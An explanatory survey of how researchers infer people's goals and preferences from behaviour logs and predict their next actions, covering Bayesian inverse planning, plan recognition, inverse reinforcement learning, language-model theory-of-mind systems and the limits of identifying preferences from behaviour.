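# Learning what people want from records of their behaviour and predicting what they will do next

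## What it means to predict a person from a record of behaviour

Behaviour prediction means using a record of what a person has done to forecast what they will do next, or to work out why they acted as they did. The record, or behaviour log, is a time-ordered list of items such as clicks, purchases, places visited or screenshots. Keyboards use such logs to suggest the next word, and shops use them to suggest the next purchase. More ambitious systems try to infer people's goals from their actions, in order to help or persuade them. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how to infer goals since the late 1970s. Language models that can read screenshots now let researchers attempt it with nearly everything someone does on a phone or computer.

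*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) defines next-action prediction as forecasting a person's next actions from the recent part of a log. In one example log, drawn from a model of the first author's habits, a researcher receives a notification, checks email and reads the reviews of a paper. The researcher then opens a dashboard that tracks experiments, and after that a chat program to divide the revisions among co-authors. In the paper's experiments, the model receives sixteen events and forecasts the next eight.

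Suppose the log stops when the researcher opens the dashboard. Anyone can check a prediction of the researcher's next action by waiting a minute. It is harder to tell what the researcher is trying to achieve. The goal may be a stronger paper, but someone who only wanted to know whether last night's run had crashed would also open the dashboard. On reflection, with time to think and the relevant facts, the researcher might prefer to have started the revisions a week ago, or to drop the paper altogether, and later entries in the log may not settle which.

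The three answers can easily differ. The system that Shaikh and colleagues built keeps written notes on its user, and one note in their worked example reads "Procrastinates heavily on paper writing and figures". That note helps predict what the researcher will do this afternoon, but it is a poor guide to how they want to spend it. Their formal definition of the task has a simpler example, in which a person snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. We can reasonably predict another snooze without knowing when the person wants to get up.

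### Actions, goals and preferences

An action is one step, and the observer chooses how large a step to count. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives a person's action in each situation. For example, after harsh reviews, a researcher might open the dashboard seven times in ten and a video site the other three. A goal is a state of affairs the person is trying to bring about, such as a revised paper submitted by the deadline. A plan is the sequence of actions meant to get there, such as seeing which experiments have run, sharing out the rest and rewriting the results. An intention is a goal together with the person's commitment to a plan for it. The philosopher Michael Bratman used commitment to distinguish an intention from a mere desire, since a researcher can want a revised paper without being committed to a plan for producing it. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021) warn in *Activity,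 Plan, and Goal Recognition* that different fields define intention very differently, and that some writers include the whole plan in it.

They also point out that one step can be both an action and a goal. For someone who wants bread, going to the bakery is an action, but before they leave the house, getting to the bakery is itself a goal. Likewise, a person might open the dashboard to make the revision, make the revision to get published, and get published to advance a career. So the question "what is the goal?" has no single right answer until someone specifies which level of goal they mean.

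A person's preferences are their ranking of outcomes, whether or not their behaviour achieves the ones they rank higher. A reward function expresses these preferences as numbers by assigning a value to each state or action. For example, a researcher's reward function might assign a high value to getting a paper accepted, a small negative value to each hour of rewriting and a small positive value to each video watched.

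Most of the mathematics places these terms inside a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes this as by far the most popular model of the observed person. It has a set of states (how far the revision has got, how many days remain), the actions open to the person in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another state. It also has a reward function and usually a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A good policy earns a high total discounted reward on average. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything that matters. A screen log rarely contains all of this, because it omits things like a conversation in the corridor or how the researcher slept.

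The same actions can also fit several goals. In *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, Kautz (1991) imagines a world with four possible goals: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Someone gets a gun, so they must be planning to hunt or rob a bank. Then they go to a bank. Robbery is the simplest single plan that covers both steps, so an observer using Kautz's logic concludes that the person is robbing the bank unless another fact rules it out. But a hunter who needs cash would do the same things, and hunters are more common than bank robbers. Kautz granted that a major strength of probabilistic methods is that they can represent how likely each plan was before the person did anything.

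Bayes's rule is the standard way to combine that prior likelihood with the evidence:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

A goal is more probable, given the observed actions, the likelier it was beforehand and the likelier it makes those actions. Suppose that when this researcher sits down after lunch, the goal is to revise the paper with probability 0.3 and to pass the time with probability 0.7, and that the researcher opens the dashboard with probability 0.6 when revising and 0.1 when passing the time. If the researcher opens the dashboard, the probability that the goal is to revise becomes (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 72 per cent.

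### Predicting through reasons and predicting from patterns

One family of methods infers a person's goal, or a whole reward function, and then predicts what someone with that goal would do. To continue the example, suppose the researcher writes to co-authors next with probability 0.5 when revising and 0.1 when passing the time. Weighting these figures by the probabilities of the two goals, 0.72 and 0.28, gives a forecast of 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.1, or about 39 per cent. Arora and Doshi list taxi routes and pedestrians' movements among the things researchers have forecast this way.

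The other family of methods estimates the policy directly, without inferring the person's reasons, by learning from past sequences which actions tend to follow which. A table that counts how often the chat program follows the dashboard is the simplest member of this family, and a language model trained further on weeks of someone's log is one of the largest. These methods need no theory of the person, and they also learn habits that serve no goal.

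Methods that rely on past sequences have more trouble when circumstances change. Arora and Doshi cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function still holds. If the researcher's group moves to a new dashboard, a table of past sequences has no entry for it. A method that has inferred the goal can still predict that the researcher will look up the results, provided it includes a description of what the new dashboard does. Predicting behaviour from people's reasons therefore requires a model of the world and an assumption about how people turn their goals into actions.

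Recent systems are hard to classify as predicting from patterns or from reasons. LongNAP, the model that Shaikh and colleagues trained, writes a guess about what the user is up to, uses the guess to search its earlier notes, revises it, and then produces a forecast. It seems safer to count LongNAP as a pattern learner that writes its patterns in English, even though these steps resemble prediction from reasons. The training rewards only a match between the forecast and what the user then did, so notes are selected for helping the forecast, and nobody checks whether they are true.

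Methods that infer a reward function are not guaranteed to find a person's true reasons either. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it observes, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

### How researchers score a forecast

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's single best guess is right. It means little without a baseline. If a user opens the chat program after the dashboard six times in ten, always guessing "chat" scores 60 per cent, and a model that scores 65 per cent has added five points. People also differ in how easy they are to predict. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LongNAP for each of twenty phone users and scored the forecasts from 0 to 1. LongNAP scored 0.46 for one user and 0.41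 for another, but its improvement over the baseline was larger for the second. A general-purpose model that saw only the latest actions had scored 0.40 for the first user and 0.24 for the second.

Accuracy also weights every action equally. Arora and Doshi argue that a policy can match the person's in every state but one and still fail, if the task depends on taking the right action in that state. They favour comparing how much reward the two policies would earn, but this requires the person's true reward function, which nobody has for a real person.

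Many models give probabilities, which need measures other than accuracy. The likelihood is the probability the model had assigned to what then happened, multiplied over all the events in the log. If two models both rank the chat program top, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, and the researcher opens it, they are equally accurate but the first has the higher likelihood. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance should happen. A model can be well calibrated by always stating the long-run average, but that forecast is useless for telling cases apart. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a model tells cases apart. For a yes-or-no event, it is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.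 Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, and a model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

F1 is a better measure than accuracy when the event being predicted is rare. If the researcher needs help in 30 hours out of 1,000, a program that never predicts a need for help is 97 per cent accurate but useless. A better program raises 20 alerts, of which 12 are right. Its precision (the share of alerts that were right) is 0.6, and its recall (the share of real cases it caught) is 0.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.48 here. The program that never raises an alert has an F1 of zero.

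Checking a forecast against what happened is harder when the forecast is a sentence, because different strings can describe nearly the same act, as "scrolls through the dashboard" and "clicks a chart on the dashboard" do. Shaikh and colleagues therefore had a language model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, rate how similar each forecast was to what happened, from 0 to 1. In one of their illustrations, a user alternates between a cricket match and an experiment dashboard. A forecast with the same alternation but some different clicks scores 0.72. One with the right two programs in partly the wrong order scores 0.52, and one that stays with cricket throughout scores 0.15. The paper treats forecasts scoring above 0.5 as mostly correct.

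Such ratings are convenient but deserve some suspicion, because the same judge supplied LongNAP's reward during training and scored its forecasts afterwards. LongNAP could have learned what the judge rates highly, while the untrained baselines had no chance to. As a check, two authors compared 300 pairs by hand. They agreed with the judge on the top three of the six methods, with LongNAP first, which is reassuring about the main result. They ranked the conventionally fine-tuned model last, while the judge ranked it fourth, but the judge's scores for the bottom three differed by only 0.03. The ratings also cannot show calibration, since they attach no probability to a forecast. To measure confidence, the paper samples twenty forecasts and measures how closely they agree. This ranks a user's forecasts from more to less certain but does not give the chance that any one of them is right.

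### Origins

Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how observers understand other people's actions, and an accompanying program. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, describes the experiments behind the theory. Subjects read a sequence of actions and paused to summarise what the actor was trying to do. They made one sketchy guess ("John is getting something to eat") and replaced it when a later action contradicted it. Most programs since have instead kept many hypotheses and narrowed them down. Blaylock names BELIEVER and the work of Henry Kautz as the field's two foundations. *Generalized Plan Recognition*, by Kautz and James Allen (1986), treated the problem as logical deduction from a library of known plans. Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *Probabilistic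 Abduction for Plan Recognition*, used probability to choose among the plans that fit. Someone still had to write every plan in advance. Treger and Kaminka (2022), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, describe how later methods dropped the library and instead assumed a rational actor, whose plans a program can generate as it needs them.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, came out of control theory. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which functions a given control law could have been designed to optimise, and *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as the first formulation of the problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell extended it to Markov decision processes and encountered the central difficulty that many reward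 functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, any behaviour is optimal.

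## How a goal is inferred from observed actions

In inverse planning, an observer works out how someone with each possible goal would sensibly act, then uses Bayes's rule to infer the person's goal from their observed actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as a model of how people understand one another.

In the example of the researcher who opened the dashboard, the probabilities used in Bayes's rule (0.6 when revising, 0.1 when passing the time) were arbitrary. Inverse planning uses a forward model to derive such probabilities from what each action would achieve for a person with a given goal.

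### A walker at a junction

Suppose a walker reaches a junction and is equally likely to want the café or the library. Turning left leaves 3 steps to the café or 5 to the library. Turning right leaves 5 steps to the café or 3 to the library. If people always took the shortest way, a single left turn would prove that the walker wanted the café. But people misjudge distances and daydream. Forward models therefore commonly assume noisy rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely without ruling out the worse ones:

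P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) / (sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions)

Q is the value of an action for someone who has that goal and acts well afterwards. In this example, Q is the negative of the number of steps left. β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the walker turns at random, and at a very high β the walker almost never goes the long way round. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this formula as one common option among many, so the exponential is a modelling choice.

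With β = 1, a walker who wants the café turns left with probability exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)), which is 0.881. A walker who wants the library turns left with probability 0.119. Bayes's rule then gives:

P(café | left) = (0.5 × 0.881) / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881

The inferred probability matches the forward probability only because the two goals were equally likely beforehand. If one walker in five wanted coffee at that hour, the same left turn would raise the probability that the walker's goal is the café from 0.2 to 0.649.

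The walker approaches a second junction with the same trade-off, where turning left saves two steps if the goal is the café and wastes two if it is the library. Averaging over both goals, as in the forecast for the researcher, gives a probability of 0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.790 for another left turn. An observer who settled on the café and ignored the library would predict a left turn with probability 0.881, which is overconfident. A second left turn would raise the probability of the café to 0.982, while a right turn would return it to 0.5.

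The inference depends a good deal on β. With β = 0.5, the probability that the walker is heading for the café is only 0.731 after one left turn, and it takes two left turns to reach 0.881. After the first left turn, the chance of a second is 0.607. An observer who underestimates β will learn too slowly from what people do, and one who overestimates it will become confident too quickly.

For any number of goals and actions, the two steps are:

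P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(first action | goal) × P(second action | goal) × …

P(next action | actions) = sum over goals of P(next action | goal) × P(goal | actions)

The sign ∝ means that the observer divides by the total so that the probabilities of the listed goals add up to one. A goal missing from the list therefore gets no probability. If the walker is going to a post office just past the café, and the observer never listed it, two left turns will still make the café look 98 per cent certain.

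The same calculation can also be used to infer hidden facts other than goals. In an example from *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), Ali picks a bar with a probability proportional to exp(quality − distance from his office). Zoe does not know where he works, but if she runs into him at a bar, she can infer that his office is probably nearby and use that to choose where to go if she wants to meet him again the next day.

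### Comparing the costs of plans

An observer can easily count a walker's remaining steps, but needs a program to find the most efficient way to finish breaking into a network or stacking lettered blocks to spell a word. A planning program takes a starting situation, a goal and a description of what each action requires and changes, then searches for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner found a way to use such programs to recognise goals, an approach called plan recognition as planning.

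Their original 2009 version kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it included the observed actions. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) describes the test, which solves the planning problem twice for each goal, once requiring the observed actions and once without that requirement, and keeps the goal if the costs are equal. But one wasted step can eliminate every goal, including the true one.

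Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the test with a probability. For each goal, the planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then:

P(observed actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

For a single left turn by the walker, Δ is −2 if the goal is the café and 2 if it is the library. With β = 1 the formula gives 0.881 and 0.119, as before.

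Comparing against plans that avoid the observed actions can separate goals that look equally likely when compared against the best plan of any kind. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with three goals on a grid, all further up than the person and one directly above. The person, who cannot move diagonally, steps up. That step is on a shortest path to each goal, so the simpler comparison with the best plan cannot separate them. But only someone heading for the goal directly above had to start by stepping up, so the step was most predictable under that goal, which therefore deserves the highest probability.

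The main example is a walk across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations. The person wanders, so the observed path is not part of a shortest route to any of them, and the 2009 test would reject all six. The 2010 method ranks them instead. After six steps, the shortest route to destination A that includes the observed path is about 3.2 units longer than the shortest route that avoids it. For destination C the difference is only about 0.8, so C is more likely. By the eleventh step, the method ranks E, the correct destination, as the most likely.

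The formula is an approximation because it considers only the best plan that contains the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one half, when it should be one quarter. For the walker's two left turns, the error is small. The formula gives the café a probability of 0.980, and the full calculation gives 0.982.

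Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of task, running the planning program twice for every candidate goal. In a delivery task with ten candidate goals, seeing half of the actions was enough to place the true goal among the most likely every time. A program that guarantees optimal plans took 813 seconds per problem on average. One that stops at the first plan it finds took about 5 seconds and did equally well. In a task of guessing which of 20 words someone was spelling with blocks, again from half of the actions, the faster program placed the true word among the most likely only 54 per cent of the time, while the program that guarantees optimal plans always did.

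Computers generated all the plans in these tests, so the results show that the method can invert a planning program but are weaker evidence about people. The method also assumes that the effects of actions are certain and that the observer and the person observed both know the starting situation completely. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes a variant that needs less computation. It takes the cost of reaching a goal from where the observer last saw the person and subtracts the cost of reaching it from the start. This ignores how the person got there, but it lets the observer compute plan costs in advance.

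### Inferring a reward function instead of choosing a goal

Two drivers with the same destination may take different roads because one hates motorways and the other hates turning across traffic. A list of destinations cannot represent these preferences. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) instead inferred a reward function, which describes how much drivers care about each property of a road.

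They described each route by 22 totals, such as miles of interstate, miles of one-lane road and the number of hard left turns. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of these totals, and the weights are what the method has to learn. It requires that the routes the model predicts have, on average, the same totals as the routes the drivers took. Many probability distributions over routes satisfy this requirement. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the requirement allows, because any other would express a preference for which the totals give no evidence. The result is:

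P(route) = exp(reward of route) / (sum of exp(reward) over all routes)

This model applies noisy rationality to whole routes, with β absorbed into the weights. To learn the weights, the algorithm compares the drivers' totals with those the model predicts. If the drivers covered more interstate miles than predicted, it raises the weight on interstate miles. It adjusts every weight this way until the totals match. On a road network, where a turn reliably leads to the next road, the search cannot get stuck on weights that fit the routes less well than the best ones.

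Once the totals agree, the model's routes earn as much reward as the drivers' own, but the learned weights may still differ from the true ones, as with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The noise assumption helps rule out setting every weight to zero, because all routes would then be equally likely, and drivers clearly favour some routes over others.

Applying the noise to whole routes can give different predictions from applying it to single turns. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B. One has its own road out of A, while the other two share a first road and then split. If the noise applies to each turn, the driver takes either road out of A with probability 0.5, so the separate route gets 0.5 and the other two get 0.25 each. These probabilities change for the return trip, although the roads are the same. If the noise applies to whole routes, each route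 gets a third in both directions. In the walker's case, with two junctions, both methods give the same predictions because either first turn leads to the same further choices.

Ziebart and colleagues trained the whole-route model on twelve weeks of location records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They then used it to predict the most likely route for 7,403 other trips, given each trip's start and end. On average, the predicted route covered 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver travelled, compared with 77.3 per cent for the model with noise on each turn and 72.4 per cent for the fastest route by expected travel time. The two models differed more in the probability they assigned to the routes drivers took, which was nearly three times as high for the whole-route model, on a geometric average.

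The model can also guess where a driver is going. Bayes's rule gives, for a driver who has gone from A to B:

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × (sum of exp(reward) over routes from B to the destination) / (sum of exp(reward) over routes from A to the destination)

The fraction is large when the driver needed to cover that ground anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a taxi heads west, a poor way to reach any of the three eastern destinations. The model then divides the probability between the two western ones, mainly according to how often drivers go to each. The same group's *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) also predicts the driver's decision at the next intersection.

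### People with false beliefs

So far, the walker has known where everything is. Suppose instead there is a one-in-five chance that the walker thinks the café and the library are in each other's places. The observer now has four hypotheses, each combining a goal with a belief. With β = 1, a left turn changes their probabilities as follows.

| Goal | Walker's belief about the map | Probability before | Chance of turning left | Probability after a left turn |
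|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Correct | 0.4 | 0.881 | 0.705 |
| Café | Wrong way round | 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.024 |
| Library | Correct | 0.4 | 0.119 | 0.095 |
| Library | Wrong way round | 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.176 |

The probability that the walker wants the café is now about 0.73, down from 0.881. If the walker does want the library, confusion about the map is a more likely explanation for the left turn than carelessness. Watching more turns won't distinguish a confused walker who wants the library from a well-informed one who wants the café, because they turn left equally often. The observer has to wait until the walker reaches the café and either goes in or looks puzzled.

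In the general version, a person's actions depend on their beliefs, which change with what they see. The forward model in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) combines a prior over goals, a prior over situations, a rule for updating beliefs, noisy choice given those beliefs, and the effect of each action on the world. Inverting this model gives a joint probability for the person's goal and beliefs.

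An observer who knows that somebody is well informed can also learn about the world by watching them. In a treasure hunt that Ying and colleagues designed, a player needs an amulet held by one of several wizards, and may pay to watch another player who knows which wizard has it. In one layout, when the other player turns right on the third step, the model infers that the wizard at the top right has the amulet and stops paying to watch.

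### People who plan badly

People make many of their mistakes while planning, but noisy rationality treats mistakes as failures to take an action the person knew was best. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a forward model of people who look only a few steps ahead.

The main example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door. A player who wants the blue gem uses a key on the first door in the way, then reaches another door with no key left, so the gem is now out of reach. A more patient player would have collected two other keys first. They point out that plan recognition as planning assumes that goals are always achievable, so it cannot infer the likely goal after an irreversible mistake. A human observer, however, would see the mistake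 as good evidence that the player wanted the blue gem.

In their forward model, the player first draws a random budget, which limits how many situations the player will consider. The player then searches for a plan, favouring, with some randomness, situations where the cost so far plus the estimated distance to the goal is low. If the budget runs out, the player follows the partial plan to the situation the search selected most recently, and plans again from there. The player also plans again if something unexpected happens. The player carries out each plan without further randomness.

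Moving the noise from acting to planning changes what the observer concludes when someone turns back. In one example, a player walks past a key, discovers that it was necessary, and returns for it. A model with noise on each action assigns a fairly high probability to people undoing their own steps for no reason, so it still rates the yellow gem as the most likely goal after the player has turned round. Under the planning model, the return is evidence of a new plan, and the most likely goal changes to the blue gem, which is correct.

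### Why the computation grows, and how sampling helps

All these methods require the observer to solve a planning problem for every goal considered, and the number of possible goals grows quickly. Someone who may or may not do each of ten errands could have any of 1,024 goals. Inferring the person's beliefs as well multiplies the number again, because each goal can be paired with each possible belief.

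The number of possible plans can also grow quickly. A row of 20 junctions with two exits each offers more than a million routes. Even for a single goal, finding the optimal plan that contains the observed actions can be very hard. According to *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024), this problem is no harder than the PSPACE-complete problems, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast.

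Plans overlap, so some of the work can be avoided. Thousands of routes across Pittsburgh, for example, end with the same few streets. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts at the destination and works backwards, storing one running total for each road segment instead of listing every route. This works when the map is small enough to store. One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tasks, in which a hacker attacks up to ten servers, has about 10³⁰ possible situations, which is too many to store.

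For problems of that size, researchers use sampling, which considers a manageable number of random guesses instead of every hypothesis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, starts with typically ten guesses for each possible goal. Each guess includes a partial plan, which the algorithm extends only when the person has acted beyond the end of it. After every observation, the algorithm gives more weight to guesses that predicted it well. It can discard guesses with very little weight and copy better ones, and an optional step reintroduces goals that it discarded too early.

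The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal highest halfway through a sequence of actions, and its average computing time per step. The standard method computes a complete policy for every goal and assumes noise on each action. The version with advance knowledge does the same, but concentrates on the situations the person will visit. Nobody could use it in practice, because it needs the whole sequence in advance.

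| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Standard method | Standard method with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 56% (2.6 s) | 42% (0.2 s) | 44% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 60% (7 s) |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 84% (4.2 s) | 49% (64 s) | 80% (2.1 s) |
| Network intrusion | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6 s) |

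The standard method did no better than chance in the maze and the intrusion task because it ran out of computing time before it had worked out sensible policies, so its poor scores there are not evidence that its theory of people was wrong. With advance knowledge, the standard method overtook the sampling algorithm in all four tasks by the three-quarter mark. The sampling algorithm also had an advantage because many of the test sequences came from the forward model it uses. Its results with five real players are more convincing. At the three-quarter mark, it ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in the spelling task.

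Random guesses can waste a lot of computation if most of them contradict the evidence. Chandra and colleagues study an observer who has only a single snapshot of a person. An older method picks a starting point, simulates a walk to a possible goal, and discards the walk unless it passes through the place in the snapshot. On a seven-by-seven grid, it needed over 300,000 simulated walks for each goal. Chandra and colleagues instead start from the place in the snapshot and simulate forwards to the goal and backwards to a possible starting point, so every walk fits the evidence. They weight the walks to correct for sampling them this way. With ten walks per goal, their method gave inferences of comparable quality. They borrowed the idea from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most of the light leaving a lamp never reaches the camera.

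A neural network can learn to map actions directly to goals without planning. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that such networks scale well with data but often mix beliefs and desires in the same internal representation. An observer then cannot change the belief while holding the desire fixed, which is possible in the table for the confused walker.

### Language models that propose the hypotheses

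A Bayesian method cannot infer a goal that is missing from its list of candidates, however fast it computes. *Who Knows What* (2026) says Bayesian methods give a principled account of how behaviour narrows down mental states, but only once somebody has specified the variables, the links between them and the probabilities. This is quick to do for a maze, but nobody can list everything a person might want in a kitchen, let alone on a computer screen. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) identifies this dependence on hand-written goals and world models as a limitation of the Bayesian approach, especially when people give open-ended instructions.

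Language models can supply some of the missing parts. CLIPS, a system that *CEMIR vs. FISER* describes, infers a person's goal from their actions and an ambiguous instruction together. If someone has laid three plates and asks for "the glasses", the plates suggest that they want three glasses. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to give that instruction if they were following each possible plan, and the rest of the calculation is ordinary inverse planning.

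*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a language model as the forward model. A person and a robot build something together, but the robot cannot see the target the person has in mind. For each candidate target, the language model generates actions a person might plausibly take and compares them with what the person did. The robot gets a probability for every target without computing an optimal policy for each, but the candidates still come from a fixed set.

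*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction as well. It uses a language model to decide which mental variables matter, propose values for them, and estimate the probability of each link between them. It then combines the estimates into a posterior with explicit arithmetic. In one example, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy, and Noor then makes a cappuccino. AutoToM has to infer which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher.

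AutoToM starts with as few variables as possible and considers only the last moment of the story. In Noor's case, this gives each answer a probability of 0.5. AutoToM scores the result by its certainty, minus a small penalty for each hidden variable. If the score is too low, it tries adding a goal, a belief or an observation. If the score is still too low, it includes an earlier moment. The enlarged model gives oat milk a probability of 0.9.

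This search also saves computation. In another example, Mark opens and closes a stove and four cabinets and is about to open the microwave, and the question is whether he thinks the salmon he wants is inside. AutoToM examines only the last of the story's 23 steps and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.998. The last step is enough because someone looking for salmon is unlikely to open a microwave he believes has none.

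Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about what people in stories and household videos believe or want. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model, it answered 82.4 per cent correctly, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone. Two earlier systems that combine language models with inverse planning, BIP-ALM and LIMP, scored 42.1 and 48.9 per cent with the same language model. Both were designed for scenes of people looking for objects in a home. LIMP scored 76.6 per cent on the set its designers had created, but 6.5 per cent on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks.

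AutoToM's advantage over models that reason at length before answering is less secure. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 74.2 per cent, about eight points behind AutoToM, but most of that gap comes from one test set, MMToM-QA, which has unusually long descriptions of household activity. Without it, the average gap is about three points, and Gemini was slightly ahead on two of the remaining four test sets. The models compared with AutoToM date from early 2025 or before, so the scores cannot show whether current models would still benefit from an explicit Bayesian calculation.

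Zhang and colleagues also used AutoToM to guide a helper in a simulated home, where it had to infer another character's goal, such as setting the table, and then help achieve it. The task went 27.7 per cent faster with AutoToM's inferences and 6.8 per cent faster with GPT-4o's. Even a helper that picked a goal at random sped up the task by 6.3 per cent on average, but it slowed it down in half of the 20 episodes. Zhang and colleagues attribute AutoToM's advantage to better estimates of its own uncertainty, which the helper took into account when planning.

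AutoToM needs a separate process to turn video into text, and it sometimes omits a relevant mental variable. Its stopping rule does not reliably catch such omissions because it measures only how certain the answer is. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, a probability of about 0.67 is enough to end the search. AutoToM can reach this threshold with the wrong answer if the language model never proposes the true goal or wrongly predicts how a person with that goal would act.

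## Why accurate prediction does not settle what a person wants

At the junction, a walker who wants the café and has a β of 1 turns left with probability 0.881. A second walker wants the library and has a β of −1, which makes worse actions more likely than better ones. Turning left leaves this walker 5 steps from the library and turning right leaves 3, so the probability of a left turn is exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(3)), which is also 0.881. The two walkers turn left with the same probability at every junction with this trade-off, so an observer could predict their turns as accurately as possible and still not know whether either walker wants the café or the library.

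The record of turns contains no evidence against the idea that a person reliably walks away from what they want. The idea sounds absurd, but the observer has to reject it on other grounds. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. An observer who sees only turns can identify the walkers' chance of turning left, but not their preferences.

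### What stays ambiguous when the model of the person is right

Even if the observer knows that people are noisily rational with a positive β, some ambiguity remains, though much of it is harmless. A walker who loses 1 unit of reward per step and has a β of 1 behaves exactly like one who loses 2 per step and has a β of 0.5, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the value. So the observer can't tell from behaviour whether someone cares a little and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses carelessly. Both walkers rank the outcomes the same way, so the difference matters mainly when weighing one person's wishes against another's.

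Potential shaping also changes the reward function without changing behaviour. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Suppose the walker gets a reward of −1 for each step and doesn't discount, so γ is 1. If Φ is minus the number of steps left to the café, the new reward is 0 for a step towards the café and −2 for a step away from it. The total reward for every route to the café rises by the same amount, so the walker chooses exactly as before. An observer can't tell whether the walker dislikes walking or dislikes going the wrong way.

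*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited observation of a noisily rational person with a known β leaves their reward function uncertain only up to potential shaping and how reward is divided among an action's possible results. If a bus stops at the north gate half the time and at the south gate otherwise, someone who boards it reveals how much they like the two gates on average, but not which one they prefer. All the remaining reward functions rank every policy in the same order, so an assistant can use any of them as long as the environment stays the same.

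A person who never makes mistakes reveals less about what they want than one who sometimes does. If β is 1, a walker who turns left 88 per cent of the time shows that turning left is better by two units, while one who always turns left shows that it is better but not by how much.

This becomes a problem when the environment changes. If the bus company drops the south gate, two passengers who always made the same choices may now make different ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example of a reward function that anyone can write down without learning anything about what the person wants. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the walker, that means −0.127 for turning left and −2.127 for turning right, with no reward for arriving anywhere. This fits the walker's past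 behaviour perfectly. But if the council builds a footbridge that makes the right turn the shorter way to the café, someone who wants coffee will start turning right, and the reward function will still give a left turn a probability of 0.881.

Economists care about this because they often want to forecast responses to a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is little past data for predicting the effect of a tax cut. Researchers instead estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effect of lower rates.

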